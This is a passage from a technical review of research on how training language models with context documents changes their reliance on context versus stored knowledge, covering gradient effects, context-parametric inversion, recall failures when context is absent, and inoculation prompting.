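so making the first feature stronger makes the trained network respond less to the second. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is practically a linear function of its weights, a choice between two classes, a small penalty on the weights, and exactly two features that overlap slightly in the training examples. Fine-tuning a language model on exam questions meets few of these conditions. The theorem is good support for the general mechanism, but it gives no estimate of how large the effect should be in Qwen3.

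*Gradient Starvation* acknowledges that starvation can help when the dominant feature in training is also present at test time, because ignoring the weaker features can prevent overfitting. For a context-trained model, this condition would hold in an application that always supplies good documents.

A low loss weakens the gradient everywhere, including in attention, so it explains why a model would learn less from a question but not why learning would shift from one part of the model to another. To look for such a shift, Uzunoglu and colleagues took the average gradient size in the feed-forward layers, which are often linked to stored facts, and divided it by the average in the attention layers at every training step.

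The ratio was lower for models trained with eight relevant documents than for models trained on questions alone in all 20 combinations of model size and subject. The difference was significant in all except law at 0.6B. In the pretraining runs, the ratio fell by 0.038 to 0.054 with each doubling of the context length, and this trend was significant at all four model sizes.

The direction of the result is very consistent, but its meaning is less clear. The fine-tuning comparison is between documents and no documents, so it doesn't separate the effect of relevance from the effect of more text. Eight sentences before a question give attention more to process, whatever they are about, and the models trained on irrelevant documents would have been the obvious control. The ratio can also fall because gradients in attention grow while those in the feed-forward layers stay the same. Gradient sizes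 also don't directly measure how much the weights change. The pretraining runs used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, which cancels out much of any lasting difference in gradient size between two parts of the model.

A more serious objection is that models can come to rely less on context during long training runs. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on synthetic data that they could solve either by using examples in the prompt or by remembering the answers in their weights. The models first learned to use the prompt, as the four-step argument would predict. With further training, they lost this ability and answered from their weights, while the loss was still falling. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports a similar shift in language models, which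 at first inferred a word's part of speech from its context and later relied more on the word itself.

So a small gradient can be enough, given time. The least-squares example is consistent with this if the reading m becomes more accurate during training. Suppose the variance of the noise in m falls from 1 to 0.001, which makes m more accurate than c. The best coefficients are then 0.91 on m and 0.09 on c, almost the reverse of their earlier values. Context contributes more only while it is the better source, and in Singh and colleagues' data the weights eventually became the better source.

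The two routes do not always compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that models trained for a long time on such a task ended up with a strategy that combines both routes, and that learning one strategy can help the other emerge.

None of this is likely to help the models in the main experiment. Five passes over a few hundred questions is a short training run, and remembering the answers to those questions would not help with new ones. The objection is stronger for pretraining, where common facts recur many times and good context might only delay a model in learning them.

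### What the model relies on when it answers

The best evidence that context training changes how models answer comes from an experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues. They again fine-tuned the three smaller Qwen3 models with eight relevant documents, but updated either only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers. The table gives the attention-only version's accuracy minus the feed-forward-only version's, in percentage points.

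| Test condition | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting context | +4.5 | +9.0 | +2.2 |
| Absent context | −1.9 | −1.9 | −2.9 |
| Misleading context | −5.9 | −10.0 | −12.0 |

Attention-only tuning made the models better at using good documents and much more vulnerable to bad ones. Since the training data was the same, the difference must come from which weights were updated. Overwritten facts in the feed-forward layers can't explain it, because attention-only tuning did not change those layers.

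The effect without context is much weaker. In the paper's own tests, it is significant only for the 4B model, with a p-value of 0.0015, compared with about 0.07 at the two smaller sizes. Even the 4B result looks doubtful, because the paper used a test that treats the two sets of answers as independent. With about 615 questions, that test would give a p-value of around 0.15 for a difference of 2.9 points near 50% accuracy. By the same calculation, the differences under misleading context are still clearly significant at all three sizes. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about how attention affects trust in documents, but little about what happens when there are none.

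Uzunoglu and colleagues also measured attention directly. For each answer token, they calculated the share of the model's attention to earlier tokens that went to the documents. They averaged this share over answers and, in each layer, took the attention head with the highest value. In the 1.7B model, fine-tuning with relevant documents gave a higher share than fine-tuning on bare questions in layers 4 to 16, and the difference was significant in all four subjects. The 0.6B, 8B and 14B models showed the same pattern, with the largest differences in the middle layers.

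This fits the explanation, but the evidence is only correlational. Attention to a token doesn't show how much the token affects the answer. The measurement used only supporting documents, so it doesn't show whether the models that attended most to misleading documents were the ones that followed them. As with the gradient ratio, the comparison models were fine-tuned without any documents. Training on context also doesn't permanently increase attention to it, since Goyal and colleagues saw that attention rise and then fall during instruction tuning.

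All of the module evidence also depends on the division of labor between attention and feed-forward layers, which Dong and colleagues' freezing experiments showed is only approximate. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) prove that a one-layer transformer with no feed-forward layers can recall facts, such as which country a landmark is in. One attention head raises the score of every country, and another lowers the score of everything that isn't true of the landmark, so the right country scores highest. When they trained a model of this kind, two of its heads took on these roles. A larger update to attention could therefore store knowledge as well as strengthen the use of context, and the gradient ratio doesn't separate these two effects.

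The third predictor in the least-squares table uses context when it is there and falls back on its stored knowledge when it isn't. Language models may not do the same unless they are trained to. Vasudeva and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on artificial facts in which the surrounding words always indicated what kind of fact came next. The model learned the facts, but its accuracy was near zero when those words were missing and it had to infer the kind of fact from a few example pairs.

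Training a model on some texts without context isn't necessarily enough to make it perform well when context is absent. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained transformers on texts from an artificial language with 32 possible grammars. Up to five labels before a text narrowed down which grammar had produced it. In half of the training texts, blanks replaced the labels, so the models trained extensively without labels and could detect when they were missing. At test time, the models had to continue a text grammatically with no labels.

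| Labels in training | Correct after 5 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

After five tokens, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed, while the model trained without labels was right about four times in five. A simple classifier reading the label-trained models' internal activations at that point could identify the grammar no better than chance, which explains why they failed. After 25 tokens, the text gave enough clues, and the label-trained models did as well as the others or slightly better. They had seen only half as many unlabeled texts as the model trained without labels, which may explain part of the gap but seems unlikely to explain a drop from 81% to zero. Average prediction loss without labels was about the same for all the models,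 so a developer who looked only at that number would have missed the problem.

The order of training may matter. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses in front of pretraining documents, then removed them for the final part of training so that the model would work without them. The resulting models consistently outperformed models pretrained the ordinary way, and training was up to 33% faster. But a web address reveals much less than a document that supports the answer, so a final phase without context might not work as well for a model trained on questions with helpful documents.

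## When fine-tuning makes models ignore the context instead

In the main experiment, fine-tuning with helpful documents left models easier to mislead. Goyal and colleagues found what looks like the opposite effect. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and tested it during fine-tuning on inputs that contradict well-known facts. The model followed the input about 30% of the time before fine-tuning. This rose to about 60% early on and then fell to about 35%, while the model's average score on standard benchmarks kept improving. They call this rise and fall context-parametric inversion.

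The training data was TULU, a general instruction-tuning dataset. Instruction tuning is SFT on many kinds of requests paired with good responses, used to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Some requests come with a passage or a table, while others only ask for a fact. The same rise and fall appeared in Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, and with the Alpaca and UltraChat datasets.

### How the tests worked

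One test has 400 questions about passages ChatGPT wrote about invented events. In one passage, an earthquake destroys Kabul in 2030 and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. The model must then name the capital of Afghanistan, and "Herat" counts as following the context while "Kabul" counts as answering from memory. A second test uses biographies of 500 real people with names and achievements swapped. In the third, the model must write a phrase that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy" instead of the famous ending, "fonder".

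During fine-tuning on TULU, Llama2-7B rose from 40% to almost 90% on the invented events and from 40% to 70% on the quotations, then declined on both. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the dataset, so repeated exposure to the same examples can't explain the decline. The decline also occurred when Goyal and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and when they prompted the model to answer only from the input context.

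Even after the fall from its peak, Llama2-7B followed the context about 35% of the time, slightly more often than before fine-tuning. Part of the early rise may come from learning to answer questions in the expected format, which a pretrained model does unreliably.

Whether a drop in context-following is bad depends on the passage. A model that answers "Kabul" has ignored an update. But when another passage falsely says that Iraq invaded Qatar in 1990, a model that answers "Kuwait" has arguably helped its user. Both answers are scored as failures to follow the context.

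### Which training examples cause the fall

Goyal and colleagues first checked whether the model was just memorizing facts that contradicted the test passages. They removed the examples that mention countries or their capitals, about 5% of Alpaca, fine-tuned Llama2-7B on the rest, and tested it on passages that gave countries the wrong capital. Reliance on the context still rose and then fell, so the change extends to facts that the fine-tuning data never mentions.

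A shortage of training examples with context doesn't seem to fully explain the drop in context reliance. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include context, but when models were trained on those alone, their reliance on context still fell after an initial rise.

Dropping the 25% of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context nearly removed the fall. The remaining examples are mostly context-critical, meaning that the model cannot predict the answer well without the context. Goyal and colleagues illustrate this with two almost identical examples. In one, the passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin in her free time, and the question asks which instrument she played. The model has no earlier information about Emmy, so it needs the passage to answer. In the other, the passage says the same about Einstein. The model can probably answer this question without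 the passage, so the example isn't context-critical, although its passage is just as informative.

To sort examples this way, they computed the perplexity of each answer without its context. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is 1 if the model assigns probability 1 to every token in the answer, and it rises as those probabilities fall. The answer about Emmy's violin has high perplexity, and the one about Einstein's has low perplexity.

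A long answer can also make its own context redundant. During training, the model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one. Suppose the context names a country and the request is for that country's five top goal scorers. The model needs the context to predict the first name, but that name reveals the country, so the model hardly needs the context for the other four.

The filtering result is the best evidence for what causes the fall. The experiment compared the filtered dataset with the full one, rather than with one missing a random 25%, so the smaller training set could in principle have affected the result. This seems unlikely, since the fall usually starts long before the model has seen three quarters of the data. The model also did worse on standard benchmarks after training on the filtered data than after training on all of Alpaca.

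### Why the fall comes after the rise

Goyal and colleagues explain the timing with a one-layer transformer that reads three tokens: a context c, a subject s and a relation r, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The score of each possible answer is

score(answer) = a_c · v_c(answer) + a_s · v_s(answer) + a_r · v_r(answer)

The attention weights a_c, a_s and a_r add up to 1, and each v measures how strongly the corresponding token supports the answer. The support from the subject, v_s, represents information the model retained from pretraining. In the main result, training changes only the attention weights.

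For Emmy, only the context supports "violin". For Einstein, both the context and the subject do, and the theory assumes that the subject supports it more strongly. Training then goes through two phases:

1. The model does badly on examples like Emmy's, so these produce most of the gradient. They push attention toward the context, and the model learns to read it.
2. The loss on these examples becomes small, and so does their gradient. Examples like Einstein's still have some loss left, and the model can reduce it by paying more attention to the subject. They now produce most of the gradient and push attention back.

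The numbers below are invented, and each gradient is again 1 minus the probability of the right token.

| | Probability of "violin" for Emmy | Gradient | Probability of "violin" for Einstein | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After learning to read the context | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

At the start of fine-tuning, Emmy's example produces a gradient nine times as large as Einstein's, and later its gradient is a fifth as large as Einstein's. Einstein's example has not changed, but little now offsets its pull toward memory. When a test passage contradicts something the model remembers, the shift in attention favors the remembered answer, which the subject supports, over the one the context supports.

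The theorem is narrower than this explanation because it assumes that at least half the training examples are context-critical and covers only two training steps. It shows that, for some learning rate, the first step raises the probability of the context's answer relative to the remembered one, and the second lowers it. It doesn't establish that this happens at the learning rates developers use, or how large the drop should be. The filtering experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the explanation than the theorem is.

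In the theory, adding context-free questions that the model can already answer also increases the pull toward the subject. If training also changes the values v, the model can store Emmy's answer, which makes her example more like Einstein's. But storing the answer only helps if the same fact comes up again, so this can't explain much of a fall that begins in the first pass through the data.

### What the attempted fixes cost

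Filtering requires a dataset that separates the context from the request, and many instruction datasets don't. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried two other remedies.

The first was to add counterfactual examples, in which a passage contains a swapped name and the correct response follows the passage. Memory gives the wrong answer on these examples, so training on them should make the model rely on memory less. When the added examples equaled 10% of Alpaca, Llama2-7B followed the altered biographies notably more often. But it did no better on the quotations, and its accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test whose passages contain the answers, fell from 76% to 62%. With TULU, the added examples equaled only 1% of the data. SQuAD accuracy did not change significantly, but the gain was minimal and the decline continued.

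The drop in SQuAD performance is odd, because a model that had become better at following passages should do well on it. Goyal and colleagues attribute the drop to the added examples, which discourage factual answers, whereas SQuAD's passages agree with the facts. If so, the model partly learned to avoid familiar answers rather than to follow the passage.

The second remedy was to update only the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes. This leaves the model less room to store new facts. It improved results on the invented events but not on the biographies or quotations, and it can lower scores on standard benchmarks.

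### Newer models

Instruction-tuned versions of models newer than Llama2-7B (2023) also tend to follow false statements less than their pretrained versions. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions of three models. Each prompt contained a false claim, either as one terse sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or as a short, coherent passage, which in Messi's case also mentions his draft into the NBA. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model followed the false claim.

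| Model | Terse, pretrained | Terse, instruction-tuned | Coherent, pretrained | Coherent, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

The difference is large for terse claims and nearly disappears for coherent passages. Instruction tuning therefore gave these models little protection against a well-written false document, but an operator who supplies a full passage of new information can still expect them to follow it most of the time. This result fits poorly with the decline in Llama2-7B, which also happened on coherent passages. However, the tests differ in that Goyal and colleagues varied where the answer appeared in the passage, while the Messi passage ends by repeating the false claim.

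Pandere and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that most affect whether a model follows context or memory. Largely the same heads mattered in both versions of each model, and suppressing just five of them made the pretrained models follow false claims 31 to 83 points less often. Instruction tuning apparently changed how strongly existing heads act rather than building a new mechanism. This is consistent with the two-phase account, but comparing finished models can't show a rise followed by a fall. Released assistants have usually had other training besides SFT, so SFT may not account for the whole difference.

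The pattern also has exceptions. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how 16 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families responded to false statements phrased in 19 ways. Instruction-tuned models generally followed the statements as often as pretrained ones or less often, but the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1% more. The main experiment also uses Qwen3, so the choice of model could explain some of the contrast with Llama2-7B.

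### Losing information under a chat template

Instruction tuning can also make a model miss information in its context even when that information doesn't conflict with what it learned in training. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside a long, unrelated text and asked eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters to retrieve it. Most of the instruction-tuned versions made more errors than the pretrained ones.

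The errors depended on the chat template, the markers that show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Without these markers, the instruction-tuned models' performance recovered, and some did better than their pretrained versions. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, retrieved 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. The model therefore still had the ability to find the sentence after fine-tuning, but used it less reliably with the template.

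Wang and colleagues connect this to attention, which shifted from the user's text toward the assistant's when they applied the template. To test the connection, they multiplied the attention to everything except the user's text by a factor below 1 and rescaled the total. This raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's score to 93.8%, recovering about half of the loss. On DROP, which requires arithmetic with facts from a passage, the same change lowered its score slightly, from 46.2 to 45.8. Lower attention to the user's text doesn't always cause errors, since Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models had the same shift and still had perfect scores at finding the sentence in texts of up to 4,000 tokens.

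They trace the bias to training examples whose responses barely rely on the user's text, much as Goyal and colleagues trace the inversion to examples like the Einstein one. Their remedy keeps these examples but labels the others. A small fine-tuned model first scores each response by its attention to the user's text, and requests whose responses score above 0.6 get a special indicator token. Only 10% of the requests in ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations, passed this threshold, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. After fine-tuning, a user can add the token to a request to make the model rely more on the supplied text.

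The indicator helped most where ordinary fine-tuning had done the most harm. Llama-2-7B retrieved 34% of the keywords after ordinary fine-tuning on ShareGPT and 70% with the indicator. SQuAD scores improved for all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, but by less than 3 points each. On MT-Bench, which rates general responses out of 10, six of the nine combinations improved, but Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT dropped from 6.5 to 5.7. All of these scores come from prompts with the indicator switched on, so they don't show how the models behave when a user leaves it out.

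### Can both findings be right?

The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning strengthens the model's reliance on whichever source, context or memory, can still reduce the loss. That source is the context when questions are hard and the documents reveal the answers. If the facts are familiar to the model and the documents merely repeat them, the context soon has little left to add, and memory can reduce the remaining loss. This explanation is an inference from two separate sets of results, and neither paper tests it.

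The findings disagree partly because the experiments made different comparisons. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared finished models trained on different inputs, while Goyal and colleagues followed one model through training. A model's reliance on context could peak and then decline, yet still be higher than that of a model trained without documents. The main experiment's training runs may also have been too short for the decline to begin.

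The scores by subject from the main experiment allow a rough check. If the explanation is right, context training should increase reliance most in the subjects where the untuned model knew least. For the 14B model, the results were:

| Subject | Untuned accuracy without documents | Increase in supporting–conflicting gap from k = 0 to k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 38.3% | 28.3 points |
| Psychology | 68.3% | 13.0 points |
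| Health | 73.0% | 22.0 points |
| Economics | 74.3% | 8.5 points |

Law and economics fit this explanation, although health and psychology are in the wrong order. Across all five model sizes, law had the largest or second-largest increase, and economics had the smallest at every size except 1.7B. This is weak support because there are only four subjects, and they differ in many other ways. It also leaves half of the explanation untested. Even in economics, supporting documents raised the untuned 14B model's accuracy from 74.3% to 83.6%, so they were not redundant, and reliance on them never fell.

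When Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on SQuAD, its reliance on passages about capital cities rose and then fell. On a simple reading of the Information Abundance Paradox, it should have risen steadily, because every SQuAD passage contains the answer word for word. So training on contexts that contain the answer is not enough to make a model steadily more dependent on context.

This is consistent with the explanation, because SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which language models usually read in pretraining. They can therefore answer many of its questions from memory. When Goyal and colleagues removed the 25% of SQuAD examples with the lowest loss without context, reliance on context no longer fell. It is still surprising that memory was useful once the model could copy the answer from the passage. Perhaps it helped the model choose between several plausible phrases.

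The model also can't have learned a separate rule for each familiar fact, since reliance on context fell even for capitals that Goyal and colleagues had removed from the training data. Certainty about a fact may not matter much at test time either. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of the five models it tested followed a single source of context in 97–100% of cases for facts they were unsure of and 94–99% for facts they were sure of. Any effect of familiar examples therefore more likely comes from a general habit the model learns from the whole training mixture.

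"The source that can still reduce the loss", like "easiest" in the four-step argument, needs a measure that doesn't depend on the outcome. One option is to compute, before training, how much including its document lowers the loss on each answer.

An experiment could test this explanation by controlling which facts a model already knows. Researchers would invent a large set of facts, teach a model a random half of them without documents, and then fine-tune two copies on questions paired with documents that state the answers. One copy would get only questions about the facts it had learned, and the other only questions about the rest, with equally informative documents for both. Researchers would regularly test both copies on a third set of facts, learned before fine-tuning, with supporting, misleading and absent context. The explanation predicts that reliance on context will rise and stay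 high in the copy trained on unfamiliar facts, and end up lower in the other. If both copies came to rely on context equally, the explanation would be wrong.

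## Absent context: knowledge never stored or stored and not retrieved

A context-trained model can fail on a question asked without supporting documents for two reasons. In a storage failure, training never put the necessary knowledge into the weights. In a recall failure, the weights hold the knowledge but the model does not retrieve it. The mechanisms described earlier allow for both. A small gradient could keep a fact from entering the weights, and in the least-squares example, the predictor stops using the reading m even though m is no worse than before.

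### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Storage failure | Recall failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request without adding information | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy can recover |
| Train briefly without context, on other questions | Little recovery | Fast recovery |
| Compare with the untuned model | No worse | Can be worse |

In the first two tests, the new wording must not hint at the answer, and the brief training must leave out the tested facts, or it would teach them. Success is also more informative than failure. If a new wording recovers the answer, the weights must have stored it, but if it fails, another wording might still work.

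The third test can rule out a pure storage failure, because a model that learns nothing from fine-tuning keeps its earlier knowledge. It can't show that recall failed, though, because training can also overwrite earlier knowledge. Rewording the question or briefly training the model on other questions would not recover overwritten knowledge.

### Facts that answer only one form of request

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) produced a nearly total recall failure in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They invented countries and capitals and trained two copies of Pythia-410M (410 million parameters) in two stages. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other copy also saw them in four other forms, including a question with its answer. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new facts, written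 only as statements. The table shows how often each copy then gave the right capital for 300 of the new facts, averaged over eight training runs.

| Request | First stage with statements only | First stage with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| - Capital of X is | 94.8% | 98.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |

The statement-only copy had clearly stored the capitals, since changing a colon to "is" in the prompt raised its score from 0% to 94.8%. Four times as much second-stage training left its score on the list form, "- Capital of X:", at exactly 0%. A tester who used only that form and then tried longer training would have wrongly concluded that the model could not learn the facts.

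The other copy did better because it had learned how to answer, and the facts in the first stage hardly mattered. First-stage training on currencies instead of capitals still gave 90.0% accuracy on the list form, and training on wrong capitals gave 63.9%. In another run, the statement-only copy saw 20% of the new facts in the other forms during the second stage. Its list-form accuracy on facts it had seen only as statements rose from 0% to 74.4%. This is close to the second test in the table of predictions, except that Jang and colleagues mixed these examples into the training instead of adding them afterward.

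They also swapped the model's internal state just before the answer. Replacing this state in failing list requests with the state from the matching statement raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. Using a state from a statement about a different country raised it to 95.1%, so the swapped-in state can't have supplied the missing capital. The opposite swap cut accuracy on statements from 99.7% to 2.3%.

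This is conclusive evidence that recall failures can occur, but a change in the last few words of the request triggered them. The main experiment keeps the question and its options the same and removes only the text before them. Jang and colleagues also have some evidence on the effect of removing preceding text. They trained the model on new facts placed among unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and it still recalled 99.5% of the facts when nothing preceded the request. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request made little difference. Unrelated text around a fact in training evidently doesn't make recall depend on that text, at least in a model of this size.

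### Facts tied to the text before them

In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to update what it knows. They trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on paragraphs containing altered facts, then asked the models about each fact without showing them the paragraph. In one altered paragraph, Marek Edelman, known for his part in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising, spent much of his working life in London.

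The later a fact came in its paragraph, the worse the models recalled it. ROUGE, a score for word overlap with the right answer, fell by up to 56% between the first facts and the last. Putting the earlier part of the paragraph before the question, with the answer removed, almost restored the probability of a correct answer. Training for 30 steps instead of 10 did not stop the decline. Zhou and colleagues call the problem Context Reliance, although it concerns missing context, not a conflict between context and memory.

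They also repeated the test on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found a steeper decline in the larger ones. The main experiment showed no such steady trend with size. Without context, models trained with relevant documents were less accurate than those trained with irrelevant ones, by 5.4 points at 0.6B, 1.7 at 8B and 6.3 at 14B.

A one-step theorem in the paper shows how a fact can be in the weights and still lose. A model reads a relevant word and a context word, pays attention to both, and takes one training step toward a new answer. Before training, the relevant word favored an old answer. Let δ be the attention on the context word divided by the attention on the relevant word, and let η be the learning rate. After the step, the scores that the model converts into probabilities are approximately:

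| | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both words present | η | 1/(1 + δ²) |
| Context word missing | η/√(1 + δ²) | 1/√(1 + δ²) |

With equal attention (δ = 1) and η = 0.8, the new answer scores 0.80 against the old answer's 0.50 when both words are present, but only 0.57 against 0.71 when the context word is missing. The training step split the new association between the two words, and the relevant word's share is too small on its own to outscore the old answer. A fact can therefore be partly stored. Here, its score of 0.57 without context would be enough if the model had no older answer to the same question.

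The theorem is too weak to show that this failure is inherent to gradient-based training, as Zhou and colleagues describe it. It shows that one step can leave a fact dependent on context, but not what happens over many steps. It also requires η to be below 1. At η = 1.2, the new answer would score higher even without the context word, 0.85 to 0.71.

The experiments favor a recall failure, with two reservations. First, the earlier part of a paragraph may make the answer easier to guess, even for a model that never stored it. Giving the same text to an unedited model would show how much of the recovery comes from guessing. Second, when Zhou and colleagues split the paragraphs and trained on single sentences, recall of later facts improved only slightly, recall of early facts got worse, and recall still declined from early to later facts. If the preceding text were the whole cause, training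 without it should have removed this decline. Zhou and colleagues suggest that splitting leaves words like "he" with nothing to refer to. Later facts may also be harder. For example, the first question about Edelman asks for a true fact that a model may already know, that he was a Polish-Jewish activist.

The proposed remedy, COIN, penalizes the model during training when its prediction from the full preceding text differs from its prediction from only the last 5 or 10 tokens. This resembles distillation methods that train a model to answer without context as it would with context. COIN reduced the drop in ROUGE from 41.8% to 22.9%, so dependence on distant text probably explains much of the drop.

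### Web addresses that disappear after pretraining

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* provides the best evidence on the speed of recovery. It put web addresses in front of pretraining documents. The table gives the average score on ten benchmarks for models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens, tested without an address in the prompt.

| Addresses in training | Average score |
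|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| On every document | 50.3 |
| On 90% of documents, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| On every document for the first 90% of training, then none | 56.7 |

A final phase of 16 billion tokens without addresses removed the deficit. An ordinary model scored 50.9 after 32 billion tokens and needed 128 billion more to reach 55.7. The address-trained model closed a gap of about that size with an eighth as many tokens, so it was probably recovering access to knowledge it already had. New material in the final phase explains little of the recovery, because the ordinary model gained only 0.7 points over the same stretch.

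The deficit was also uneven. The model's score fell from 64.8 to 37.2 on CommonsenseQA and from 42.7 to 28.8 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. These two declines account for about three quarters of the drop in the average. The model lost only 2.7 points on ARC-Easy, which has easier science questions, and gained 5.8 on TruthfulQA. If it had stored less knowledge in general, its scores would probably have fallen more evenly.

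Changing the prompt also helped. Even after the final phase, putting a trivia site's address before CommonsenseQA questions raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. The trivia site's address doesn't contain the answers, so the additional correct answers must have come from the model's weights.

Both results favor recall failure as the explanation, but they involve a kind of context that gives a model little reason not to store facts. Replacing the addresses with random strings produced the same average of 56.7, so the addresses seem to help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Unlike an address, a document that states the answer could lead the model to store less. Also, 16 billion tokens is a substantial amount of training, though small compared with pretraining.

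The artificial grammars of Higuchi and colleagues show both kinds of failure in the same model. As described above, their label-trained models almost always failed to continue a text after five tokens and did well after 25. Let x be the text so far, y its continuation and j the labels that identify the grammar. Then

P(y | x) = Σⱼ P(j | x) · P(y | x, j)

The first factor infers the grammar from the text, and the second continues the text under that grammar. When the labels are in the input, the model only has to learn the second factor.

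The label-trained models had stored the grammars, since they succeeded when given 25 tokens. They lacked the skill of identifying a grammar from five tokens, and that skill seems never to have been stored, because a classifier found no trace of the grammar in their activations. One measurement fits poorly with this account. At the fifth position, only the model trained without labels could go on to complete the text, yet its next-token loss was 0.8867, almost the same as the 0.8866 of the model trained with five labels.

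Higuchi and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training texts, but the failure still occurred. In the web-address experiment, removing the addresses from 10% of the documents was enough to prevent it. The benchmark prompts in that experiment included five worked examples, which may have given the model as many clues as the longer texts did in the grammar experiment.

### Models with retrieval switched off

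Two older systems lost little performance without their retrieved text. One is RETRO, introduced by Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. RETRO splits text into chunks of 64 tokens and, before predicting a chunk, looks up passages similar to the previous one in a database of up to 2 trillion tokens. A separate encoder reads these passages, and extra attention layers pass the result to the main model. Retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times larger. Even so, switching it off at test time caused what Borgeaud and colleagues call "limited performance degradation" compared with ordinary transformers.

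RETRO without retrieval was not much worse than a model that never had it, so useful context doesn't always keep knowledge out of the weights. Two features of RETRO's design may explain this. The retrieved passages resemble the previous chunk and come from other documents, so they often don't contain the next words. RETRO also trains regularly without retrieval, because the first chunk of every 2,048-token sequence, about 3% of the training tokens, has no retrieved text. However, the comparison is based on average text prediction, which can hide large losses on particular tasks, as the grammar experiment showed.

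Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) scaled the method up in *InstructRetro*. They took a 43-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens without retrieval, trained it on 100 billion more with retrieval, and then instruction-tuned it. When they removed the retrieval encoder from the finished model, the results were "comparable".

InstructRetro is weak evidence about absent context. Over 90% of the model's pretraining was done without retrieval, so it had plenty of opportunity to store knowledge before retrieval was added. The encoder was also switched off during instruction tuning, much like the final phase without web addresses. And the question-answering tests still put documents in the prompt, so the model still had access to outside text. The results show that a model can adapt to losing a source of context, but they don't distinguish knowledge that was never stored from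 knowledge that was stored and not retrieved.

### Instructions that keep a trait from spreading

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses the effect of missing context. When training data teaches an unwanted trait along with something useful, developers add an instruction that asks for the trait, fine-tune the model, and then remove the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other requests in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish half came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model reliably answered in French once the instruction was removed.

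Tan and colleagues' explanation is similar to how the Information Abundance Paradox explains the loss of accuracy. They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the weights to change the model's general behavior. Another paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), provides some support. Instructions that brought out an unwanted behavior more strongly before training usually worked better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. In a fifth setting, several instructions worked even though none had brought out the behavior beforehand, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

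A mismatch between training and test prompts is not enough to produce the full effect. In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, unrelated instructions, such as one not to write code in C#, worked much worse. Similarly, irrelevant documents did less harm than relevant ones in the main experiment. But the mismatch may still contribute. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites an argument by Riché and Warncke that a fixed training prompt can make any trait depend on it, even one it doesn't mention. Consistent with this, when Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters, the instruction about Spanish also weakened the habit of writing in capitals, although this did not happen in a Qwen model.

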